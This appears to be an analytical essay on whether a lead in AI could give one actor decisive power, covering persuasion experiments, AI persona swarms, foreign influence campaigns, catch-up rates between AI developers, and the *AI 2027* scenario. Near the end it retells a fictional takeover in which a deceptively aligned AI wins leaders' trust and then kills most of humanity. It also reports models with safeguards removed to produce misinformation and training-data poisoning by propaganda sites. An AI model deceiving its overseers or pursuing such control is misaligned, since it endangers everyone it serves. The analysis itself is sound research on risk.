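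Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and AISI, led most of the studies described here, and Rand worked on both the 2025 project and the election experiments. The studies used large samples and careful methods, but replication by unconnected groups would make the findings more secure.

### Whether a better model persuades much more

AI's persuasive advantage over humans would not help the leading actor much against a rival that also has AI. The leading actor would need a model that persuades much better than other models, and the most obvious way to get one is to build a bigger model.

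In the 2025 conversations, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The best models of the time averaged 10.6 points, so a leader with ten times as much computing power could expect about 12.2. At this rate, a five-point advantage would take about 1,400 times a rival's computing power. The gain may be smaller for the best commercial models, among which Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable connection between size and persuasion.

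Model size matters even less for single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages by 24 models on 10 American political issues. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. According to Bocconi University's account of the study, larger models did better only because they were more likely to stay coherent and on topic, and their advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. A campaign that relies on leaflets or social media posts would therefore gain very little from having the best AI.

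An actor with a more advanced AI could gain a larger advantage from conversations than from single messages. In the 2025 project, people who talked with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed their minds 41% to 52% more than people who read a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from interaction. The first result is more convincing because it comes from a larger sample, although the two studies also differed in their issues and methods.

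A developer might also get ahead through post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than twice the gain from ten times the computing power. OpenAI has not explained what it changed. A company that found a way to make its models much more persuasive and kept it secret could have a real lead for a time.

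### How cheaply others could catch up

The same project also tested training specifically for persuasion. The researchers recorded 56,283 conversations and how far each had changed the participant's mind, then used this data to train a second model to predict which replies would persuade. For each reply, the system wrote at least 12 candidates and sent the one the second model predicted would be most persuasive.

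This raised the effect of two freely available models by an average of 2.3 points, from a starting level of 7.3. For the most advanced commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, from 9.8. The gap between the groups shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8, though this comparison is rough because the two averages come from partly different experiments. One of the free models was small enough to run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues report that training raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

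Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models can become "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That is true of some of those systems, but the newer GPT-4o, released in March 2025, had an effect of 11.8 points, well above the laptop model's. A rival with cheap tools could therefore get close to the leader but might not match it.

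The training data are harder to get than the model. AISI does not allow the release of most transcripts from the 2026 contest, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models. But a government or a national campaign could easily afford to collect new ones. If 56,283 people each spent 15 minutes on the task at £12 an hour, they would be paid about £170,000 in total. A company whose chatbot talks with hundreds of millions of people could collect far more conversations, though it would still need some way to tell when users had changed their minds. A collection that large may offer the best chance of a lasting lead in persuasion if more data of this kind keep improving the results, but no one has yet published evidence on whether they do.

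Personal data added little to persuasion in the 2025 project. Giving models a participant's views and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender and party, increased the effect by only 0.4 points on average. Tailoring arguments to an individual can only help if different people respond to different arguments, and some earlier research disputes that they do, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. A state with a file on every citizen might know much more, including whom each person trusts and what they fear. The experiments don't cover such knowledge, but they give little support to the idea that ordinary marketing data would make a leader unbeatable.

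### Whether human resistance sets a ceiling

If there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded, others will soon catch up with the first actor to reach it. Persuasion through factual claims does seem to have a limit, because people have to read the claims. In the 2026 contest, the unrestricted models sent about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. They made three times as many claims as the slowed-down models and gained about four points more. If another four points also required three times as many claims, and the replies grew in proportion, the reader would need 24 minutes. Few people would read for that long without being paid. A better model might instead choose its claims more skillfully, but the experiments can't show how much that would help.

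The best results have not risen much so far. From their 2025 data, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the best model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The newer models in the 2026 contest had an average effect of 13.9 points without special training. The two studies used different issues and control conversations, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a sudden jump in ability.

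People resist persuasion more on some subjects than on others. The smallest effects on stated votes came from the American presidential election, where almost everyone already had an opinion about Trump. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the largest shift came when 500 people discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most had probably thought about much less. In the 2026 contest, AI's advantage over humans was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Persuasive AI may therefore be weakest on the question of who should govern and strongest on obscure questions, which can still matter a great deal to a company seeking a change in regulation.

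Persuasion also depends on who people think is speaking. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. A government whose models had a reputation for propaganda might lose some of its advantage, unless it could hide where the messages came from. Knowing that a message comes from AI has not been enough to protect people. In the election experiments, the AI persuaded American voters even though they knew it would try to.

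These experiments differ greatly from the case that worried Fearon, in which AI gains control over the people who command a country's nuclear weapons. The participants were members of the public answering questions about policies, candidates and small donations. An official deciding whether to surrender would have advisers, secret information and a great deal to lose. Nobody has tested whether AI could persuade such an official over months of private conversation, and a 14-minute chat about British policy is weak evidence either way.

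## From persuading individuals to dominating an information environment

The AI models that beat champion debaters had an audience because researchers paid people to take part. A real campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. People must then trust the message enough to consider it, and it must still influence them when they vote or make some other decision, by which time they will probably have heard from the other side. To dominate an information environment, meaning everything a population sees and hears about public affairs, an actor has to do all this with most of the population while preventing its rivals from doing the same.

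### What reach is worth

Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and an AI system talks to some of them before an election. Of those it talks to, 4% switch to its candidate, and a third of the switchers still support that candidate on election day. Both numbers are plausible, given the experiments, if the election is about a month away. The system then gains

$$V = N \times r \times e \times d$$

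votes, where N is the number of voters, r is the reach (the share of voters it talks to), e is the effect and d is the share of the effect that lasts. With a reach of 5%, it gains about 6,700 votes. With a reach of 60%, it gains 80,000. If all the switchers would otherwise have voted for the main opponent, each one changes the margin by two votes. In that case 80,000 switchers could overturn a lead of almost 1.6 percentage points, and 6,700 could overturn a lead of about 0.13 points.

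An opponent with its own system wins some voters back. If the effects simply add up, the leader's net gain is

$$V = N \times d \times (r_1 e_1 - r_2 e_2)$$

where 1 stands for the leader and 2 for the opponent.

| Leader's reach | Leader's effect | Opponent's reach | Opponent's effect | Leader's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 points | None | None | 6,700 votes |
| 5% | 8 points | None | None | 13,300 votes |
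| 60% | 4 points | None | None | 80,000 votes |
| 60% | 4 points | 60% | 4 points | 0 votes |
| 60% | 5 points | 60% | 4 points | 20,000 votes |
| 60% | 4 points | 5% | 4 points | 73,300 votes |

An equal opponent would probably cancel most of a leader's gain but rarely all of it, because one of them may reach voters last. Even so, a leader gains far more by keeping its opponent away from voters than by being a quarter more persuasive.

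Reach also matters more than skill because it varies much more between campaigns. One campaign can easily reach a hundred times as many people as another, while the best model in the 2025 experiments was about twice as persuasive as one small enough to run on a laptop. If a campaign reaches 5% of voters, the 15% improvement in persuasiveness that came with ten times as much computing power would raise its gain from 6,700 votes to 7,700. Reaching 6% of voters instead would raise it to 8,000.

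The formula treats all voters alike and counts every contact as a full conversation. In practice, the people who are easiest to reach often already agree, and someone who glances at a post is exposed to much less persuasion than someone who argues with a chatbot for 15 minutes.

### Swarms of AI personas

A traditional botnet posts much the same message from hundreds of automated accounts. Platforms often catch it because independent people would not behave so alike. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI to remove this weakness. The paper appeared in the journal *Science*, and its 22 authors include Bostrom and Rand. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

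- keeps the same identities and memories over time
- works towards shared goals while varying its tone and content
- adapts in real time to how people and platforms respond
- needs very little human supervision
- can operate on several platforms

A botnet trying to sway a village's online group about a new bypass might post 200 copies of one slogan, and the members would laugh or complain to the platform. A swarm might instead consist of a dozen invented residents who had spent a year discussing lost cats and bin collections. When the bypass came up, they would disagree at first, then most would come round to supporting it. Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to hold it, so a dozen apparently independent voices may persuade them more than one good argument.

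Swarms would therefore help most with building trust and making an effect last. A persona that has posed as a neighbour for a year is more believable than a stranger, and if it stays active it can repeat its case before the last effect fades. Swarms would help less with reach, because the personas still have to find real people who will listen. They could also harass politicians, journalists and researchers into withdrawing from public life, which would remove opposing voices without persuading anyone.

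Schroeder and colleagues are forecasting these harms, which they say depend on how platforms and governments behave. They do not measure a swarm's effect on public opinion. They expect platforms to act if fake accounts drive real users away, but only as much as needed to keep people engaged.

They also argue that friendly swarms could not cancel out hostile ones, because outrage and fear spread faster than careful argument and honest defenders will not impersonate or deceive people. This is a good reason to doubt that a democracy could match a hostile state post for post, but it doesn't apply to two equally unscrupulous rivals. In the conversation experiments, false claims were no more persuasive than true ones, so honesty probably reduces the attention defenders get more than their power to persuade.

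### Foreign campaigns and their audiences

Some advocates of AGI expect it to do far more than shift a few thousand votes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists the powers they attribute to it, including tools to "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems". The foreign campaigns that researchers have measured had far smaller effects.

The best-known influence campaign took place before modern AI. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't consider it a complete failure, because Russia also wanted to spread distrust. They think it was weak partly because human staff were expensive and slow, problems that AI could reduce.

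By September 2025, AI had not solved the problem of reach for Chinese and Russian influence operations. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) uses data collected up to that month and was written for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), a research body in Helsinki. Hanhijärvi finds that both countries mostly use AI to speed up familiar tasks, such as translating posts, inventing profile pictures and copying news sites. Most of the operations attracted little attention from real users.

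The most advanced system Hanhijärvi describes belongs to GoLaxy, a Chinese company with close ties to the security services and the armed forces. According to leaked documents, China used the company's technology to monitor public opinion and prepare operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. The system tracks individual users, writes messages to suit them and can converse with them in real time. This is close to what the persuasion experiments tested, but Hanhijärvi does not report how many people the system reached or whether it changed their minds.

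She does mention one operation with a large audience, a network of more than 30 pro-Chinese YouTube accounts that researchers exposed in December 2023. The accounts had drawn over 120 million views. Some of those views may have been accidental or lasted only a few seconds, and one person can account for many. Still, the network shows that a covert campaign can sometimes find a mass audience.

Russia is well behind China in AI and relies heavily on tools that anyone can buy. Hanhijärvi finds that this has not limited the scale or impact of its campaigns. Russian contractors run many experiments, often amateurish, and leaked documents show that they count Western media coverage as a success. Journalists who expose an unsuccessful operation may therefore give it an audience.

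AI developers see a different part of the same activity, because some operators use their models. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation had used its tools to write anti-American articles in Spanish, and mainstream outlets in Latin America published some of them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on an Iranian operation that had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025. That is about seven a month, which one person could have written without AI. A developer can detect misuse only of its own models, so operators who run an open-weight model themselves don't appear in its reports.

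### The American midterm elections

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, American officials and researchers expected foreign governments to use AI more heavily. Lianhe Zaobao's *【美国中期选举】美情报人士：中俄伊利用生成式AI介入选举*, drawing on Bloomberg's coverage, reported that Russia was trying to discredit members of Congress who supported Ukraine, China was targeting races that mattered for American policy towards China, and Iran wanted to weaken trust in the whole electoral system. The Trump administration had meanwhile closed both the FBI's task force on foreign influence and a similar centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

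One Russian operation did find an audience. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how a new account with few followers posted two fake videos about a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Fifteen automated accounts shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and one video had roughly 857,000 views within a day of its release. By the following evening, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. AI probably helped to make the videos, but most of the operation's reach came from people who already had followers.

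Fake accounts without such help did badly. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that Cyabra, a social media monitoring company, studied 274,000 posts about six midterm races. About one post in nine showed signs of coming from fake or coordinated accounts, yet real users received 99.8% of the views on X. If both figures described the same posts, the average genuine post would have had about 60 times as many views as the average fake one. The comparison is rough because Cyabra counted posts on four platforms but views only on X.

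CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reported after the vote that foreign efforts appeared minimal overall. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 1,000 bots to boost over 150,000 posts it had produced on X, which targeted American, Israeli and French elections at the same time.

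Domestic campaigns bought far more reach. Researchers counted nearly 300 AI-generated political advertisements, mostly from Republicans. Spending on them exceeded $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. One advertisement showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, and another showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards about the September 11 attacks. Both men won. Many of the scenes were too absurd to believe, and voters may have resented the attempt to manipulate them.

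However, the Democrats' landslide is a poor test, because a campaign could have moved thousands of votes without changing the outcome, and some operations may still be undiscovered. The 2024 presidential election was closer, and Matishak (2026) reports in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that American intelligence agencies found no evidence of successful foreign interference in it. His sources were anonymous and the assessment is secret, so outsiders cannot check what the agencies counted as success.

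Timing could make a small operation more effective. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that when falsehoods spread just before a vote, there is little time to correct them. In the example of 10 million voters, a system that reached 5% of them on the last day would gain up to 20,000 votes instead of 6,700, because none of the effect would have faded.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) are more alarmed in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. They describe an automated campaign of false health claims that reached over 85,000 people in seven days and led 347 users to begin repeating the claims. Their account doesn't make clear whether these people were real or simulated. If the numbers are real, about 0.4% of those reached repeated the claims, and the campaign would have needed an audience about 70 times larger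 to reach 60% of 10 million voters. The speed is still impressive for a system with so little human supervision.

Even a much better foreign influence campaign could not shut out its rivals. Other foreign governments would keep talking, and so would the target country's own politicians, journalists and celebrities, who usually have much larger audiences. A foreign state can tip a very close election or make a quarrel worse, and either might be valuable to it. But to gain lasting control over what another population believes, it would need power over the channels people there use.

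### Controlling the channel

A social media platform can change what people see without persuading anyone. Its ranking system determines which posts appear first, and its staff can suspend accounts, as X did over the fake videos. The same powers would let an owner hide a legitimate candidate's posts, and the candidate might not notice for some time. An owner whose platform had most of a country's social media users could reach them and exclude rivals, although the rivals could still use television, other platforms or door-to-door canvassing.

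Swarms could make existing channels more powerful. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking systems will rely more on signs of trust such as fame, follower numbers and verified accounts. Attention would move from ordinary people to celebrities, politicians and big brands. It might also move to professional journalists, which could make manipulation harder.

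The maker of a widely used AI assistant would have some of the same power and would be harder to catch. People come to an assistant with questions, so it doesn't have to find an audience, and many of them already trust it with their work or their health. Suppose 40% of the 10 million voters use one company's assistant, and a slight slant in its answers persuades 0.5% of them. They use it every week, so the effect doesn't fade. The company would gain 20,000 votes, three times as many as the foreign campaign gained by reaching 5% of voters with an effect eight times as large.

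Hanhijärvi reports that Chinese AI assistants already tend to reflect the Communist Party's version of events, and she cites an audit by the company NewsGuard in which Chinese models failed 60% of the time when tested on pro-China claims. She also sees signs that leading firms in the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, are moving from American models to Chinese, Russian and Emirati ones. A state whose models became the standard in many countries could influence what people there read about it for years, especially on subjects where they had no other source.

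Outsiders try to influence assistants too. Russia's Pravda network publishes thousands of articles a day on more than 200 websites that few people read. Researchers think the articles are meant mainly for the programs that collect text to train AI models, and some chatbots have cited the sites as sources. This is a cheap way to reach an assistant's users, but the developer can remove the sites from its data once it knows about them.

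Competition is the main limit on an AI assistant maker's power to influence its users. Several companies offer assistants of similar quality, and a suspicious user can ask three of them the same question. A slant of half a percentage point would be invisible in any one answer, but researchers could find it by comparing thousands of answers. The company's employees might also reveal it. A maker could exclude its rivals only if nearly everyone used its product or a government banned the rest.

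Governments have the strongest form of control because they can give orders to both platforms and the companies that make AI assistants. Schroeder and colleagues say that perhaps the most dangerous defence they consider is having AI systems answer propaganda on a government's behalf, since the government could use them to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would allow such systems only with independent oversight, public criteria and clear labels on everything the systems post, conditions that an authoritarian government would have no reason to accept.

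### Persuading the few people who decide

A state that wants another country to surrender, or a company that wants a law repealed, may need to persuade only a handful of people. The difficulty of reaching a large audience then matters much less. The actor can also study each person for months and spend more on each conversation than any election campaign could.

Fearon's extreme case is an AI that controls the people who command nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he allows that this could undo deterrence, but only if one side can do it before the other. He adds that an AI able to turn generals against their own country without them noticing would cause problems far beyond the armed forces. It might work just as well on the officials of the country that built it.

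Influence over leaders doesn't have to be so extreme. A minister might ask an AI assistant to summarise 400 pages of intelligence or set out three options for a crisis. Whoever controls the assistant can decide what it leaves out, and the minister may never know that a fourth option existed. A head of government is unlikely to trust a foreign rival's assistant with secret work, so a foreign state would have to tamper with a domestic one. The company that built the assistant, or a faction inside the government, would have a much easier task. (AI could also help such a faction seize power directly in a coup, which needs loyal machines more than persuasion.)

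Shared decisions offer some protection. Suppose an AI system raises the chance that an official agrees to a concession from 10% to 30%. If one leader decides alone, the chance of a concession is 30%. If five of nine committee members must agree and each decides independently, the chance rises from less than 0.1% to about 10%. If all nine relied on the same assistant, however, their decisions would not be independent, and the committee might be almost as easy to influence as a single leader.

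An actor could exclude its rivals from one leader's office long enough to affect one decision. Some decisions, such as withdrawing troops or signing a treaty, are hard to reverse, but a successor may reject everything else the leader agreed to. To turn influence over leaders into lasting dominance, an actor would have to keep control through elections, dismissals and deaths. No known case suggests that AI can do this. That is weaker evidence than the lack of successful mass campaigns, because anyone who succeeded in controlling leaders would keep it secret.

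### Equal access and mass subversion

Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, expects everyone involved in elections to use persuasive AI before long. He writes in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion* that access will then be equal unless someone bars some of the users, and that what matters will be how each side uses the technology. On this view, having a persuasive model gives no advantage once everyone has one, although a cleverer campaign can still win. Likewise, in the voter example, neither of two equal opponents gains an advantage from the 60% reach they share.

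The evidence on access mostly supports him. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia tried to make eight models produce misinformation and succeeded in between 5.75% and 80% of attempts, depending on the model. The highest figure came from an open-weight model whose safeguards someone had removed. A campaign that a leading developer turns away can therefore use another model. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also urge Western governments to consider using the same tools against their adversaries, so one side is unlikely to have the technology to itself.

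Fearon expects the result to be worse than a draw. He thinks individuals and small groups will use AI to run better influence campaigns, which will spread distrust until governments and societies can no longer act together. He calls this "mass subversion". He considers it "fanciful" that an AI could quickly get huge majorities to believe whatever its master wanted, though he writes that not much could be done against an AI that could. He also thinks states would find it even harder to limit propaganda by agreement than to limit AI-designed weapons.

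Distrust seems easier to produce than belief. Ahmed told CNA that the greater threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, partly because people who know about deepfakes can dismiss real evidence as fake. Accusations of interference can also reduce trust. In a televised address in July 2026, President Trump warned that American election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that he offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election.

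People who trust no one are hard to lead, even for the actor that caused their distrust. Some actors could still benefit from that distrust. A state that shields its own people from foreign media can weaken an open society it cannot control by spreading distrust there, without suffering as much in return. A government might also exploit distrust among its own people. Schroeder and colleagues warn that if people lose confidence in courts and electoral commissions, they may accept "emergency" measures such as a postponed election.

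Olejnik and Fearon both have in mind societies where many people can speak. A government that blocks foreign websites, licenses AI assistants and jails its critics bars other users, which creates the exception Olejnik allows for. It also prevents the clash of stories that produces the distrust Fearon describes. In the voter example, a government that reaches 60% of the population and limits an equally skilled opposition to 5% keeps 73,300 of its 80,000 votes.

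Such a government doesn't need to persuade most people. Hanhijärvi cites a 2013 study by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues, who found that Chinese censors allowed criticism of the government but silenced posts that might lead to collective action. People who privately dislike their rulers are much less dangerous to them if each thinks the others are content. AI would make this kind of censorship easier, because a model can read every public message and pick out the few worth censoring. OpenAI has already caught users linked to China asking how to collect information on dissidents in real time and pass it to the authorities.

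Control of this kind could meet the conditions for a decisive advantage over domestic rivals. The opposition could not reply, organise or recover, and each year of silence would make the next easier to enforce. This control would not give the government power over other states, whose citizens and leaders would still hear other views. It also depends much more on police and laws than on having the best AI. A model a year out of date could sort messages and repeat the official line well enough for a ruler who already controlled the channels.

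## How long rivals stay behind, and what happens when leads are combined

An actor that wants to dominate foreign rivals needs an AI lead that lasts long enough to use, while a ruler who already controls a country's media can make do with AI that is a year old. Mostly the same general models are used for hacking, virology questions and political argument, and none of them has kept the lead for long since 2024.

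### How fast leads have closed

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest run at the top, a little over three months. Since February 2024 the top-scoring model has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks.

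A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. On Epoch AI's list of record scores, OpenAI models led from September 2024 until the end of March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook them. OpenAI retook the lead 16 days later.

Rivals that don't train their own models can download open-weight ones. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026. It had earlier measured a gap of three months and 7 points, so the gap has grown slightly.

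Four months probably understates the gap. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

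In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. He may have been right, although China seemed to catch up soon afterwards. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, ten weeks after Amodei's statement. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But most of these benchmarks didn't test hacking, and government testers still found Kimi K3 well behind in that area.

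All these figures are for models that outsiders can test. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could have a longer lead without anyone outside knowing.

### How rivals catch up, and what slows them

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can keep up. This matters in practice because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined.

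A poorer developer can try to do better research. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has invented several methods that save computing power. But developers use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs, so the richer company can try more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

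Copying an advance takes less work than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, which had shown that the approach worked. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. The leader benefits too, since it can read its rivals' papers and hire their staff. Even a company that learned every secret of a new model on its release day might need three months to train its own.

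Training a model to imitate another model's outputs, usually called distillation, helps followers more than leaders. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, but a very small one scored only 28.9%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation is equivalent to multiplying a follower's computing power several times. If it were equivalent to a fourfold increase, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to two-and-a-half-fold.

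Theft could save a follower the whole cost of training. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, China's leading AI company is more than six months behind, and the Chinese Communist Party orders its hackers to steal the parameters of the leading American model. A follower with stolen parameters would still need enough chips to run the model, and would need another theft or its own research to keep up once the leader built a better one. Open release gives followers a model's parameters legally, but they can't rely on it. Meta's chief executive praised open models in a 2024 essay, and less than two years later his company was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed.

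American export controls are the main obstacle for Chinese developers, because the controls limit access to the best chips and Chinese chip makers are still behind. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. A leader can also withhold its strongest model from the public, which prevents followers from training their own models on its outputs.

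### When an equal model is not enough

Two actors with the same model may still differ greatly in power, partly because one can run more copies of it. If the leader has enough chips to run 100,000 copies as researchers, a rival with a tenth as many chips can run 10,000.

The other differences lie outside computing. In biology, a rival also needs laboratories, private data and factories. Manufacturing problems like those that held back Novavax could delay it more than a weaker model would. In influence operations, a rival needs accounts that people follow and have reason to trust. Making a fake local resident believable may take a year, much longer than the afternoon needed to copy a model.

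The same differences can help a rival with weaker AI. A country with more drug factories may produce a new medicine before the country whose AI designed it, and a political party with a popular television channel doesn't need the most persuasive model. A lead in AI is therefore a poor predictor of who leads in biology or influence operations.

Some people who expect AI to transform the world quickly predict nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft. In an essay described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho argue that such predictions often rest entirely on models becoming more capable, with no serious analysis of how hard the machines would be to build.

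### One model and many leads

Earlier military leads were narrower than a lead in AI might be, since better submarines did not help a country develop vaccines. A general AI model could improve its owner's hacking, biology, propaganda and factory planning in the same month, so rivals would have to prepare in all of these fields at once. This breadth is the best reason to think that a lead in AI is different. But a rival that matched the model would also catch up in every field, except where it still lacked the necessary laboratories or audiences.

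The follower may never catch up if AI starts to speed up AI research. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The ratio between leader and follower stays the same if every AI grows exponentially, but a small lead becomes a larger one if growth is faster than that. In his worst case, one actor makes a single leap, such as an invention that multiplies computing power by a hundred, and uses it to find every other improvement before anyone else.

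The difference is easiest to see with a follower who always reaches each level L months after the leader. With exponential growth that doubles capability every D months, the leader's advantage is

$$R = 2^{L/D}$$

and it never changes. One simple form of faster growth makes capability proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present month and T is the month at which the formula would give an infinite result. The advantage is then

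$$R = 1 + \frac{L}{T - t}$$

which rises as T approaches.

| Months before T | Exponential growth, six months behind | Accelerating growth, six months behind | Accelerating growth, two months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 12 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The exponential column assumes a doubling every 12 months. In the accelerating columns, the follower stays six months behind, but that lag becomes a much larger gap in ability. Real capability can't grow to infinity, and shortages of chips or slow experiments might end the acceleration long before the last row. AI that was seven times as capable also wouldn't make cells grow seven times as fast.

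It is hard to tell whether anything like this has begun. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expects that to change within a few years, and thinks the richest developers could then pull away from the others even if their share of the world's computing power stayed the same.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a detailed story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts out three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. According to the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, by mid-2027 that research runs ten times as fast as it would with humans alone. At that speed, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary work.

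In the darker of the story's two endings, OpenBrain and the government wrongly believe that the company's AI shares their aims. The AI wins the trust of political and business leaders, who let it build factories and robots on an enormous scale. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control, and in mid-2030 it kills most of humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

In the story, the AI combines its leads. It persuades governments to trust it, and their trust lets it build factories and robot armies. By the time it uses a biological weapon, nobody can retaliate. A biological attack on its own would leave governments and armies able to respond. The AI's success therefore depends mostly on persuasion and industry, and biology matters only in the last step.

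Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario assumes everybody else stands still. In the same scenario, people have cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and a world with such medicine should also be able to defend itself against disease. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne infections fourfold, instant tests threefold and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, which multiply to an 18-fold cut. A disease that would otherwise pass from each patient to 15 others would then pass to fewer than one on average, and would die out.

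Buterin argues that, under the story's own assumptions, the world's buildings could be equipped quickly. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install lamps, sensors and filters. He makes similar arguments about the other domains. Software developers with good AI could find the flaws in a program before releasing it. People could use their own AI to check what a more persuasive one tells them, and at first it might be enough for politicians and officials to have one.

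Buterin admits that these defences work only if no single AI controls physical security everywhere, the attacker can't hack all the defences at once, and the attacker doesn't control what people read so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. If each of these three conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all three would be met only about half the time. He replies that defence needn't be reliable, because an AI that was already powerful would have a lot to lose, and a good chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

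### Whether anyone would build the defences

Daniel Kokotajlo, replying in a series of comments, agrees that a friendly rival with comparable AI could foil any particular plan. But he expects no such rival to exist by then, because the leading AI and its company will have bought, absorbed or ruined the others. He also thinks a six-month lead is "probably too big" to overcome during such rapid progress. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier (Kokotajlo 2025, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). At least one would need AI it could trust, and he fears that making AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

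Several companies' released models are that close now. This is some evidence against Kokotajlo's picture, but it dates from before the rapid phase he describes, when companies would have a much stronger incentive to keep models in-house. He has also said that he and his co-authors don't expect events to move quite as fast as in the story, or to be so tidy.

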